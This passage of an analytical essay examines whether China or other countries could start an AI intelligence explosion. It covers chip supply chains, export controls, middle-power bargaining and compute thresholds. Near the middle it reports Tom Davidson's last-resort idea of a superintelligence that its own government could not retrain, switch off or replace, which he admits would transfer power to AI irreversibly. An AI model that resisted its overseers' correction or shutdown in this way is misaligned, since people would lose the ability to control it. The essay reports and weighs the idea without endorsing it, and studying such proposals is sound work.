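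So far, Beijing has concentrated on making chips. Kyle Chan compares its effort to build a self-sufficient semiconductor industry to the Manhattan Project, with Huawei coordinating a network of factories and equipment makers. Beijing hasn't made a similar move to take over AI companies. Some speculated that the state's chip investment fund would lead DeepSeek's funding round, but South China Morning Post's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* reports that Liang became the largest investor himself, with about 20 billion yuan. He told the other investors that the government wouldn't give him a cent. ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, because the Communist Party could put great pressure on a small company.

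Liang expects the industry to consolidate through competition, perhaps to two large and two small model companies. This would reduce duplication without a government takeover, but it could take years.

### What would show that China could do it

A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be strong evidence that China could manage without American hardware. LongCat shows that a large training run on such chips is possible, but not yet that the resulting model can compete with the best. Epoch AI would also have been too pessimistic if Huawei produced well over a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using Chinese memory, or if a Chinese EUV machine were working in a factory. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

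Knowing how much of their own research Chinese companies have automated would be just as informative. Anthropic says that in August Claude could do a quarter of its research with only high-level supervision. If DeepSeek's models could do the same for DeepSeek, the company would be much closer to an intelligence explosion than its small stock of chips suggests. If Chinese companies kept matching American scores while AI gave their researchers little help, their short lag would be a poor guide to whether they could start an intelligence explosion.

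The strongest evidence for this view would be a major Chinese advance that American companies later copied. A cheaper way to run existing models wouldn't be enough, because it wouldn't show that China could find the next step by itself. Continual learning would be a better test, since Liang thinks the whole field is still looking for a method that works. If DeepSeek found one first and American companies rebuilt their models around it, it would be hard to argue that China can only follow. American companies keep many of their methods secret, though, so outsiders might not see the copying. If instead an American company solved the problem and Chinese companies still had nothing similar several years later, even with more chips, Liang would have been wrong to think that compute was all they lacked.

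## The view that it depends on many countries

Most of the foreign AI chips in Chinese data centres combine an American design, Taiwanese manufacturing and Korean memory. American companies rely on the same suppliers. People who hold a third view argue that because of this shared dependence, no country, including the United States, could reach superintelligence alone.

Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States needs partners. Rhodium, a research firm known for its work on China, compares the United States and its allies with China on eight layers of technology, from raw materials to finished applications. The United States and its allies dominate semiconductors and cloud computing, but only as a group. Rhodium thinks only China has a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency in all eight. *No Gas, No Chips* (2026), from the think tank AEI, likewise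 says that self-sufficiency in the US chip industry "is not realistic".

Both reports are about producing technology. A country could be essential to the chip industry and still be unable to stop an intelligence explosion that runs on existing chips.

### Who could withhold what

American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most AI chips. They use specialised software that only companies in the United States and allied countries sell. American export controls already keep the best of these chips from China.

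TSMC then makes the chip, mostly in Taiwan. According to ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, Taiwan has 92% of the world's capacity for the most complex logic chips, and the United States had none in 2022. TSMC has since begun production in Arizona, where one of its six planned factories was operating by early 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. President Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* doubts that the new factories will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition reaches a decisive stage. More than factories would also have to move, since Nvidia's Vera Rubin system relies on 150 partners in Taiwan.

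No country could replace Taiwan's advanced chips in under five years, according to *After Hormuz, is Taiwan the next economic shock* (Invezz, 2026). The figure is a rough one from a financial news site, but TSMC's Arizona project makes it believable. The company's plans there date from 2020, and about six years later it had one working factory.

South Korea may control a tighter choke point. The Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung make about 85% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and the American company Micron makes the rest. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the supply of this memory and of advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor in one unit, limited the output of AI chips in 2025 more than the supply of processors did. If Korean deliveries stopped, Micron would have to make more than six times as much as it does now to fill the gap. China's CXMT is two to three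 years behind in ordinary memory and has not yet shown that it can mass-produce high-bandwidth memory.

The Netherlands could stop ASML from selling new EUV lithography machines, but this would have little effect for a long time because TSMC and others already have machines. Refusing to service those machines would have an effect sooner. The US Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would force the Netherlands and Japan to restrict maintenance and spare parts for advanced equipment in Chinese factories. Rhodium Group warns that the equipment could then degrade and eventually fail. TSMC would have the same problem if the Dutch government imposed the same restrictions on it. No other company makes EUV machines, and Chinese ones are probably years away.

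Japan supplies other chipmaking equipment, notably from Tokyo Electron. It also supplies photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on which a lithography machine prints a circuit. China's experience suggests that replacing foreign equipment takes many years. Foreign companies still have about three-quarters of the Chinese market, although in late 2025 a local firm, Naura, overtook Tokyo Electron there in equipment other than lithography.

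Many of the raw materials come from China. It is the leading refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic materials that Rhodium considers, including the rare earths in chipmaking machines' magnets. It also produces about 79% of the world's germanium, an ingredient of fibre-optic cable. A rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more of this cable than an ordinary server rack. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), a report by a commission that advises the US Congress, reports that China also makes roughly half the world's circuit boards. Losing this supply would likely shut down American electronics manufacturing in several sectors.

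China has already used some of this power. It restricted germanium exports in 2023, and in October 2025 it announced licence requirements for foreign-made magnets containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths. It then delayed those rules for a year as part of a trade truce. Opening a rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Rhodium cites. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, puts China's direct share of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers receive at just over 5%. That share is small, but a factory can't run if it lacks even one essential material.

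A government that can withhold something may not be free to do so. The AI Futures Project places TSMC in the American sphere of influence because it depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. The MATCH Act would apply American law to Dutch and Japanese companies. Washington can therefore recruit these suppliers against China much more easily than they could act against Washington.

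### What a supply shock would cost

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. Epoch AI researcher Daniel Carey traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He then modelled the effects of a shock in Taiwan and of decoupling (a break in trade ties).

Input-output tables can reveal dependence that trade statistics miss. If an American company buys a Malaysian server that contains a Chinese circuit board, the customs record shows an import from Malaysia, but researchers can use the tables to trace the board back to China. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) used this method in *Hidden Exposure* to show that the United States relies on foreign suppliers, and on China in particular, much more than trade data suggest. Chips used to be hard to trace this way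 because the tables grouped them with computers and other electronics. An OECD paper, *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*, uses newer tables that separate them.

The figure of 2.7 is good evidence that China has more to lose from a general chip shortage, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Input-output tables cover cars, phones and everything else with a chip in it, while an intelligence explosion depends on a narrow class of chips that TSMC makes mainly for American customers. China already has to manage without much of that supply, and its regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories. A blockade of Taiwan could therefore slow American AI more than Chinese AI, even if it did more damage to the Chinese economy. Chinese AI would still be affected, since a large part of China's compute comes from smuggled and rented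 Nvidia chips, which TSMC also makes.

Everybody would lose from a war over Taiwan. In the worst case that Bloomberg Economics (2026) modelled, a conflict between the United States and China would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of its output. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, raise the possibility that ASML's machines could deter such a war better than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons. But relying on the supply chain to keep the peace is risky, because Xi Jinping's interest in Taiwan is older than the AI boom and, the Council on Foreign Relations argues, exists regardless of any economic benefit.

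### Chips that are already installed

The main objection to the third view is that a supplier can withhold only future chips. TSMC can't take back a processor that is already running in Tennessee. If an intelligence explosion is short enough, it could be over before the lack of new chips matters.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the leading company's stock of chips grew at the same 2.5-fold rate, it would become about 3.7 times as large during the 17 months that an intelligence explosion takes in Chan and colleagues' example. If suppliers cut the company off on the first day, it would end those 17 months with 27% of the chips it would otherwise have had.

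The example assumes a fixed stock of chips, so even if new supplies were cut off on the first day, the explosion would still take about 17 months. The leader would lose the chance to go faster by adding more chips.

The same equation gives a rough idea of how much faster. Research labour, E, now depends on the number of chips, K, as well as on software quality, A, so E = kAK. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β) × K^λ. The table shows how long software progress would take to reach ten times its starting speed if K grew 2.5-fold a year until deliveries stopped. Both columns use r = 1.39.

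| When new chips stop arriving | Months to a tenfold speed-up, λ = 1.40 | Months to a tenfold speed-up, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 9 | 12 |
| Six months after full automation | 10 | 15 |
| Three months after full automation | 12 | 18 |
| At full automation | 17 | 23 |

A cut-off on the first day would delay the leader by 8 to 11 months, but the same cut-off six months later would delay it by only one to three. The early months are also when an explosion is hardest to recognise from outside, so a supplier government that waited for clear evidence would lose most of its ability to slow the leader.

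The leader could also make up for some of the loss by moving compute to research. Half of OpenAI's compute served customers at the end of 2025. Moving that half to research would have doubled its research compute, equal to about nine months of growth at the 2.5-fold annual rate. Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, so a determined government could also reassign chips from advertising or video recommendations.

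A software-driven path to superintelligence assumes that software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, a software-driven intelligence explosion is impossible if research experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. Nobody knows whether they do, but if they do, progress would stall without new chips, and Taiwan and South Korea would come close to having a veto over it.

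Suppliers have more power before the explosion begins. If deliveries stopped a year before AI research was expected to be fully automated, the leader would have about 40% of the chips it would otherwise have had by the expected date. It would probably also reach full automation later, because it would have less compute for training and experiments during that year.

### Trading supplies for access

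Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, wants middle powers to use their leverage before it runs out. Middle powers are countries other than the United States and China with significant wealth, industry or military strength, and Davidson is thinking mainly of Britain, the rest of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He advises them to insist on access to American models, on the same commercial terms as American companies and with comparable access for their armed forces. He advises against developing their own frontier AI because catching up with the United States seems very hard.

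Access to AI might be enough to keep these countries prosperous. AI has to be combined with factories, physical labour, expert knowledge, supplier relationships and trusted brands before it creates much value. Davidson notes that companies selling a general-purpose technology often keep only a small part of the value it creates, and that competition between AI companies might lower prices. Most of the gains would then go to the owners of the factories and the other things AI needs, and most of those are outside the United States.

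He offers this as a hope, and it could fail if one company gets so far ahead that it can charge almost anything, if robots replace much of the labour, or if the United States builds more of the factories itself.

Access is also easy to lose. In 2026 an American export control order forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for all users days after its launch, because somebody had found a way around its safeguards. Davidson therefore wants middle powers to give the United States strong reasons not to cut them off. They could host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, buy large stakes in AI companies once they go public, and support American foreign policy. Above all, they could offer chips in exchange for access, and threaten to sell the chips and chipmaking equipment to China if the United States refused.

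Davidson concedes that this threat is well outside what politicians would now consider. It is most believable if the race is close, because the United States could then lose the race if it lost its suppliers. Davidson is inconsistent about how close the race will be. He first says that American companies will likely develop superintelligence, but later calls it "genuinely unclear" which country will do so first.

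The threat would also take effect slowly, because China would need time to turn Dutch machines into chips, and an intelligence explosion might be over by then. Finished Taiwanese chips would help China much sooner. China is a better fallback for access to models than Davidson's plan requires, because anyone can already download leading Chinese models, and nobody can revoke the downloaded copies. But a middle power without enough chips would still struggle to run them on a large scale.

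Middle powers would also have to act together. A reader of Davidson's essay asked whether they would stay united or make separate deals with Washington. South Korea might do very well by selling memory while Taiwan held back chips, although an AI chip needs both.

Davidson recognises that the leverage from future supplies might not last. Once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need its allies and could break its promises. He therefore suggests that middle powers eventually demand kill switches, which would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The switches would give them power over chips already installed, but an American government seems very unlikely to agree to them.

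Davidson's last resort is a superintelligence designed to refuse any order to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. He admits that this would mean an irrevocable transfer of power to AI, and that other countries would find it very hard to verify. He thinks middle powers should start pressing for it early, for example by asking for transparency about the rules that govern the US government's AI systems, because their bargaining position gets weaker every year.

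### Building at home

The opposing case is based on the same fear of losing access. A country that runs its own models in its own data centres doesn't need the US government's permission to use them. Europe 2031 adds that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's compute.

Its scenario ends with a proposal for Europe to triple its share of the world's AI data centre capacity to 15% by 2031. That would be roughly 56 gigawatts out of about 370, compared with 21 gigawatts under current plans, and nearly twice what the whole world had at the start of 2026. The sites would be spread across the continent, wherever there is suitable land and a grid connection. Nordic hydropower, French nuclear plants and Iberian solar farms would supply much of the electricity, and Germany and Poland could reuse the grid connections of old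 industrial areas.

No European government has adopted this target, and the proposal concerns data centres more than the companies that would train models in them. It also depends on foreign chips. Europe 2031 expects Europe to obtain more American-designed chips partly by using its position in the supply chain. Europe would therefore bargain with much the same assets as Davidson's middle powers, but ask for hardware instead of access. Most of its gain would come from the US share, which would fall by about nine percentage points. An American government that considered compute decisive would probably resist.

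Timing is a bigger problem. Even if Europe had committed in 2026, most of the additional capacity would have opened in 2030 or 2031. A European frontier project would therefore come too late for an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028, but it could matter for one in the 2030s.

Britain might have a shortcut, which is to take over Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm. Another reader of Davidson's essay pointed out that both are still registered in Britain, and called taking them over one of the "nuclear options". A takeover would give the British government some of the world's best AI researchers, if they stayed, but not Google's data centres in the United States.

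Davidson's advice is more realistic for the next few years, but the two plans overlap because he also wants middle powers to host data centres. Europe could first rent those sites to American companies in return for access, and decide later whether to train its own frontier models there.

### Who could stop it, delay it or profit from it

A country can stop an explosion already under way only if it can reach the chips. The United States, which hosts most of the world's AI compute, is in the best position to do this. The United Arab Emirates and other hosts of American chips have more immediate power than Taiwan because they control the electricity. But they host only a small share of the world's compute, and a leading company could move its most important work home.

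Taiwan and South Korea could each delay an American intelligence explosion by most of a year if they stopped deliveries when it began, and by more if they acted earlier. They could stop it only if software progress needed a growing supply of chips. The Netherlands and Japan would have to act years ahead to have the same effect, unless they refused to service machines that TSMC already uses. China could delay new American data centres by withholding rare earths, germanium or circuit boards, but like the others it could do little about chips already running.

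China would also hurt itself by slowing American data centre construction. Hsiao (2026), in *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports*, reports Bloomberg Economics' view that this construction is driving the hardware export boom that has supported China's growth this year. The economic harm to China could outweigh its strategic gain.

Most other countries can only profit from AI, by hosting data centres, supplying power equipment or using it in their own industries. Data centre projects announced in India since 2025 would total nearly 20 gigawatts if developers built them all. The countries that could cause a delay are also profiting, which makes an early cut-off unlikely. Taiwan and South Korea would have to give up their best customers at the height of a boom, before anyone could show that an intelligence explosion had begun.

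## How much computing power it takes, and which countries have enough

Taiwan and South Korea can hold back only new chips, so it matters how many chips an intelligence explosion needs. The three views disagree on this. Many countries may already have enough if better software takes little compute to find, but perhaps only the United States does if finding it takes vast numbers of experiments.

An automated research project would use most of its chips to run the AI researchers and the experiments they design, which are mostly small training runs to see whether an idea works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a third use, training the next model, and treats each of the three as a separate possible bottleneck. A country could have plenty of chips for one use and too few for another.

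### Running the researchers

Chan and colleagues estimated that one American company could run about 20 million AI researchers. China as a whole has about a seventh of America's compute, and a project with a seventh of that company's compute could run about 2.9 million. With the same tenfold margin of error in either direction, the range is 290,000 to 29 million.

Projects with much less computing power than OpenAI could still run a large workforce of AI researchers. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the estimate works out to roughly 12 AI researchers per H100-equivalent. At that rate, DeepSeek could run about 240,000 on its roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, far more than the number of people any AI company employs.

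This assumes that an expert-level system needs about as much compute to run as today's models. If it needed a hundred times as much, the project with a seventh of the compute could still run 29,000 AI researchers, but DeepSeek could run only 2,400, not many more than a large company's human staff. Unless expert-level systems need that much, the compute required to run AI researchers rules out very few countries.

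### Running their experiments

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, describes a typical month at an AI company. Most of the compute goes into one big training run, and several teams share the rest. Each team does one small training run a week, with tiny ones in between to find bugs, and ideas that work at one size are tried at the next. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the teams would still have to wait for the runs to finish.

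In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure whether more researchers, or better ones, can make up for a shortage of experiments at leading AI companies. Their growth equation resembles the one Chan and colleagues use, but it combines labour and research compute into a single quantity, research effort. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well one input can replace the other.

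- If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes. A growing workforce can make up for a fixed stock of chips, and the condition for an explosion is the usual one, r above 1.
- If σ is below 1, they are complements. With a fixed stock of chips, research effort has a ceiling, however many researchers join. An explosion is then possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

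The ceiling can be very low. If σ is 0.5 and compute accounts for half of research spending, an unlimited supply of free researchers could at most double the research effort.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, one per company for each year covered, of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. The companies' response should show σ, because a company that can easily replace people with chips will buy many more chips per employee when chips get cheaper.

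In the first model, which counts raw compute, the estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58. At that value the two are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips need not stop an intelligence explosion.

The second model counts experiments that are close to the size of the company's largest training runs. Each computing operation got cheaper every year, but the largest runs grew so fast that the price of one experiment of that size rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on these experiments, as they would if they couldn't manage without them. This model estimates σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

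The answer for the same companies and years therefore reverses depending on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of near-frontier experiments.

The data can't show which of the two models is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption is a bigger problem for the second model, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. After adjusting for training compute, only the number of staff varies. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason.

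The first estimate, 2.58, is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only the years from 2020 lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could easily be below 1. Calculating the price of compute another way gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe all their checks as giving qualitatively similar results, but their own conditions set a threshold at 1, which lies between 0.89 and 2.58.

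The rest of the economy also offers a broader reason to expect some bottleneck. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argues that inputs elsewhere often complement each other and that AI research may be similar. But Epoch AI knows of no good estimate for AI research either.

### Learning from small experiments

The two models differ mainly in how much they assume researchers can learn about large AI models from small experiments. A company that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth the size of its largest can do a thousand times as many with the same computing power. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't remove the bottleneck, which eases only if researchers keep getting better at predicting the results of large runs from small ones.

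Chan and colleagues think small experiments might be enough, since researchers can already predict some results from very small runs. The main difficulty is that some methods are much more useful at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller size might discard it.

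Davidson accepts that such methods count against a software-driven explosion but thinks the effect is small. Historical estimates would exaggerate software progress if they compared methods across years of growth in compute, but he guesses that companies compare methods every few months.

His example also suggests that a country with smaller training runs would not lose much. If the method's benefit grows evenly between the two sizes (on a logarithmic scale), a rival whose runs are a seventh as large would get a benefit of about 3.2 times instead of 4 times.

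### A thousand times the talent, 25 times the speed

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the effect of scarce experiments more directly. They imagine a company with an AI system as good as the best human researcher. The company can run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human researchers, and each copy works 30 times as fast as a human. That is equivalent to 900 times the human workforce, or about 1,000 times in the AI Futures Project's later summary. They expect this to speed up software progress only 25-fold, because the stock of chips stays the same.

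| AI system, with no increase in training compute | Speed of software progress, compared with people working alone |
| --- | --- |
| As good as the best coder, but faster and cheaper | 5× |
| As good as the best AI researcher, but faster and cheaper | 25× |
| Vastly better than the best AI researcher | 250× |
| Vastly better than people at every intellectual task | 2,000× |

In the first row, coding becomes about 100 times as fast, but progress becomes only five times as fast because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

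In the last two rows, the company still has the same number of chips for training, but its researchers have become much better, and progress is hundreds or thousands of times as fast. Scarce compute limits the gains from more researchers much more than the gains from cleverer ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast is about a year from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project cites the 25-fold figure to argue that Chinese talent can't outweigh American chips, but the figure comes from a forecast in which a fixed stock of chips is enough for an intelligence explosion.

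The figure of 25 is an educated guess. It combines three methods and relies most on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that the forecast depends substantially on intuition, and they have since published a newer model. Even in the original forecast, the 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100.

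The AI Futures Project says OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff, and takes this as a sign that compute matters more. This is weak evidence of how much compute matters for experiments, because much of the compute spending goes to serving customers.

The r model would give a much higher figure than 25-fold. With λ = 1.40, a workforce 1,000 times as large makes progress about 16,000 times as fast, because the model ignores limits on experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also omits these limits from its model and leaves them to future research.

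In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill, who produced the estimates of r, show how much this omission could matter. They consider the intermediate case, in which σ is exactly 1 and compute gets about two-thirds of the weight in research effort. Adding researchers then always helps, but doubling their number raises research effort by only about 26% if the chips stay the same. The effective value of r falls by about two-thirds, from an average of 1.39 to 0.46. At that value, progress under fully automated research would slow down over time.

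With those weights and λ = 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers makes progress 25 times as fast, the same figure Kokotajlo and Lifland give. They used a different method, so the match is partly luck, but it shows that two very different forecasts can rest on the same estimate of how much the number of researchers matters. Ho and Whitfill's calculation of an explosion leaves out gains in the quality of each researcher, while Kokotajlo and Lifland expect most of the speedup to come from those gains.

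Better researchers could get more out of the same chips in several ways. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a discussion of *AI 2027*, sets out what a 2,500-fold speed-up might take: choosing experiments ten times as well, learning five times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and using 25 times less compute for each one. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement, as the essay points out. But the 25-fold saving in compute alone would more than make up for a sevenfold shortage of chips, unless the project's rivals achieved it too.

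### How far behind a rival with fewer chips would start

Ord adds compute to the growth equation, which makes the speed of progress proportional to compute raised to the power λ. If two projects start with the same software, the ratio of their starting speeds therefore depends only on their compute. For example, if λ is 1.40 and neither project copies from the other, a rival with half the leader's compute would start 2^1.40, or about 2.6, times slower, and one with a seventh would start about 15 times slower.

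A slower start also slows all later progress. In Chan and colleagues' example, the leader completes nine doublings of software quality in 17 months. The rival with half the compute would need almost four years, and the rival with a seventh would need more than 21 years.

The table applies the same formula to real amounts of compute, using OpenAI's total at the end of 2025 as the leader's compute. It also includes lower values of λ, since 1.40 is probably too high.

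| Compute in one project | H100-equivalents | AI researchers | Times slower, λ = 1.40 | Times slower, λ = 1 | Times slower, λ = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 20 million | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half as much | 850,000 | 10 million | 2.6 | 2 | 1.4 |
| A seventh as much | 240,000 | 2.9 million | 15 | 7 | 2.6 |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre | 81,000 | 950,000 | 71 | 21 | 4.6 |
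| DeepSeek | 20,000 | 240,000 | 500 | 85 | 9 |

How much a smaller project loses depends heavily on the value chosen for λ, and nobody knows whether a value estimated from human researchers applies to millions of AI researchers. If the second ten million AI researchers mostly repeat the work of the first ten million, λ is low at that scale and a smaller project loses much less.

The illustration leaves out a good deal else:

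- Copying. DeepSeek would hardly have stayed within 12 to 18 months of the leaders if it had learned nothing from them.
- The starting point. Both projects have fully automated researchers on the same day, though a rival with fewer chips would probably build them later.
- Customers. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve them. If it went on doing so while a rival with a seventh of its compute put everything into research, the rival would start about 6 times slower instead of 15.
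- New chips. Both stocks stay fixed, although the American one has been growing faster.
- The type of chip. Huawei's chips do relatively better at running models than at training them, so a Chinese project might have plenty of researchers and a shortage of experiments.
- Waiting. If a training run takes at least a few weeks however many chips it uses, the leader can't take full advantage of its larger stock.

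A pooled Chinese project would be a much closer rival than one with a seventh of the compute. At the end of 2025, the American leader would have had 1.3 to 1.5 times as much compute as the pooled project. Even at λ = 1.40, the Chinese project would have started 1.4 to 1.8 times slower.

Whitfill and Wu's second model measures experiments against the size of a company's own largest training run. By that measure, a rival in a smaller country with a seventh of the leader's chips could run just as many near-frontier experiments as the leader by making its largest model a seventh as big. If those experiments were the only bottleneck, the rival's methods would improve at the same rate, though its models would stay smaller. But in this second model, a software-driven explosion is very unlikely for either company.

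### What the 2026 models took to train

Frontier models need less compute than most outsiders thought. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, added that many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The total includes the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). A reader replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

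An H100 running at 40% of its 16-bit peak does about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take 2.9 million chip-days. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done that many in under two days. Horinger would need about five weeks if its Huawei chips ran as efficiently as the same amount of Nvidia compute, which is optimistic. DeepSeek's chips would need nearly five months. Meituan has already used Chinese chips to train a model that took about a tenth as many operations.

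The final training run uses only part of the compute a project needs. If it uses a fifth, as Cunningham estimates for Chinese developers, the whole project needs 5 × 10^26 operations. All of OpenAI's chips together could do that in nine days, while Horinger would take six months and DeepSeek two years. One large data centre is therefore enough to develop a model of this size, but probably not to do so quickly and repeatedly.

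Anthropic's disclosure supports the view that China could manage without the United States, but the final model may have needed little compute only because a great deal went into the research behind it. If so, a country with only enough compute for the final run can follow the leader but can't replace it. Anthropic had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, enough to do 10^26 operations about 150 times in a year, yet it released only a handful of models. Even after allowing for customers, a lot of compute is left over, and some of it must go to experiments. Kaplan says algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

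The split between these uses would be more informative than the size of any training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, gives a first snapshot of the company's own allocation. Several years of such figures from several companies would let Whitfill and Wu replace their weakest assumption.

### What the falling loss shows

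A second piece of evidence from 2026 concerns pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model that has finished the first stage of training predicts text it hasn't seen. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). All 13 were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

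Followers may soon need much less compute to reach a given ability if better software caused the change, but they may not if OpenAI simply trained on many more chips. A METR researcher quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) thinks greater efficiency is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

But one jump at one company could have other explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up the first stage of training. The bend in the curve comes at about the time of a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president described as two years of research arriving together. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply the improvements it had saved up and use the chips that had accumulated. On this account, ordinary human research and a backlog of hardware explain most of the change,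 and the fast decline should end when the backlog runs out.

The loss record alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. It would help to know how much compute each of the 13 models took. Anthropic's figures show that its models improved a great deal in 2026 without very large training runs. This makes the software explanation more believable, but the figures come from a different company.

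### Which countries have enough

Nobody knows how much compute an intelligence explosion needs, so the three thresholds below show which countries would have enough under different assumptions. The thresholds are round numbers chosen for illustration, and each is for a single project.

| Threshold | H100-equivalents | When it would be enough | Countries that have it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | about 100,000 | Small experiments teach nearly everything | The United States, China and probably several others |
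| Middle | 1–2 million | Research needs about what the leading companies had at the end of 2025 | The United States, and China if it pools its chips |
| High | 10 million or more, and growing | Experiments must grow along with frontier models | The United States only, from about 2027 |

A project at the low threshold could run more than a million AI researchers or do 10^26 operations in a month, but not both at once. The threshold is 0.5% of the AI compute that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Europe as a whole had about ten times the threshold, but spread over many sites and owners. Mistral's planned campus in France, with 500,000 chips, would easily pass the threshold. The Gulf states and Malaysia may also host enough chips, but American or Chinese companies use many of them. A country would also need a model good enough to do the research, which for now would mean downloading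 a Chinese one or persuading an American company to share one.

At least three US companies meet the middle threshold: OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. China would meet it only if its government took chips from their current users, which it has shown little sign of doing. Europe had about a million H100-equivalents in total, so it would have had to put practically every AI chip on the continent into one project to reach the threshold.

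No company had reached the high threshold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI thought OpenAI's compute could grow about fourfold again in 2026, which would bring it to roughly 7 million H100-equivalents and past 10 million during 2027. China might reach the threshold around 2030, when Huawei could be making 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year on optimistic assumptions. An explosion at this threshold would no longer run on software alone, because it would also require a growing supply of chips, and the United States couldn't stay above the threshold without Taiwan and South Korea.

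The middle threshold fits the current evidence slightly better than the others. Anthropic's training figures make it unlikely that frontier models need tens of millions of chips. But the only company where METR has measured a clear acceleration had over a million H100-equivalents, and nobody has shown a similar acceleration with a tenth as many. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how far the teams with less compute fall behind. An AI company could run that experiment within months, and the results would be better evidence about China's chances than another count of its chips.

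The thresholds also change as training becomes more efficient. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, a project with a seventh of the leader's compute could train a model as capable as today's leading one about 13 months from now, provided it had learned the leader's methods by then.

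## Whether the first country's lead would grow

A rival that takes 13 months to match today's best model loses little if the leader keeps its present pace, but it may never catch up if the leader starts an intelligence explosion during those months. Which country starts first therefore matters much more if a small lead becomes unbeatable than if followers can catch up.

### A lead in months and a lead in capability

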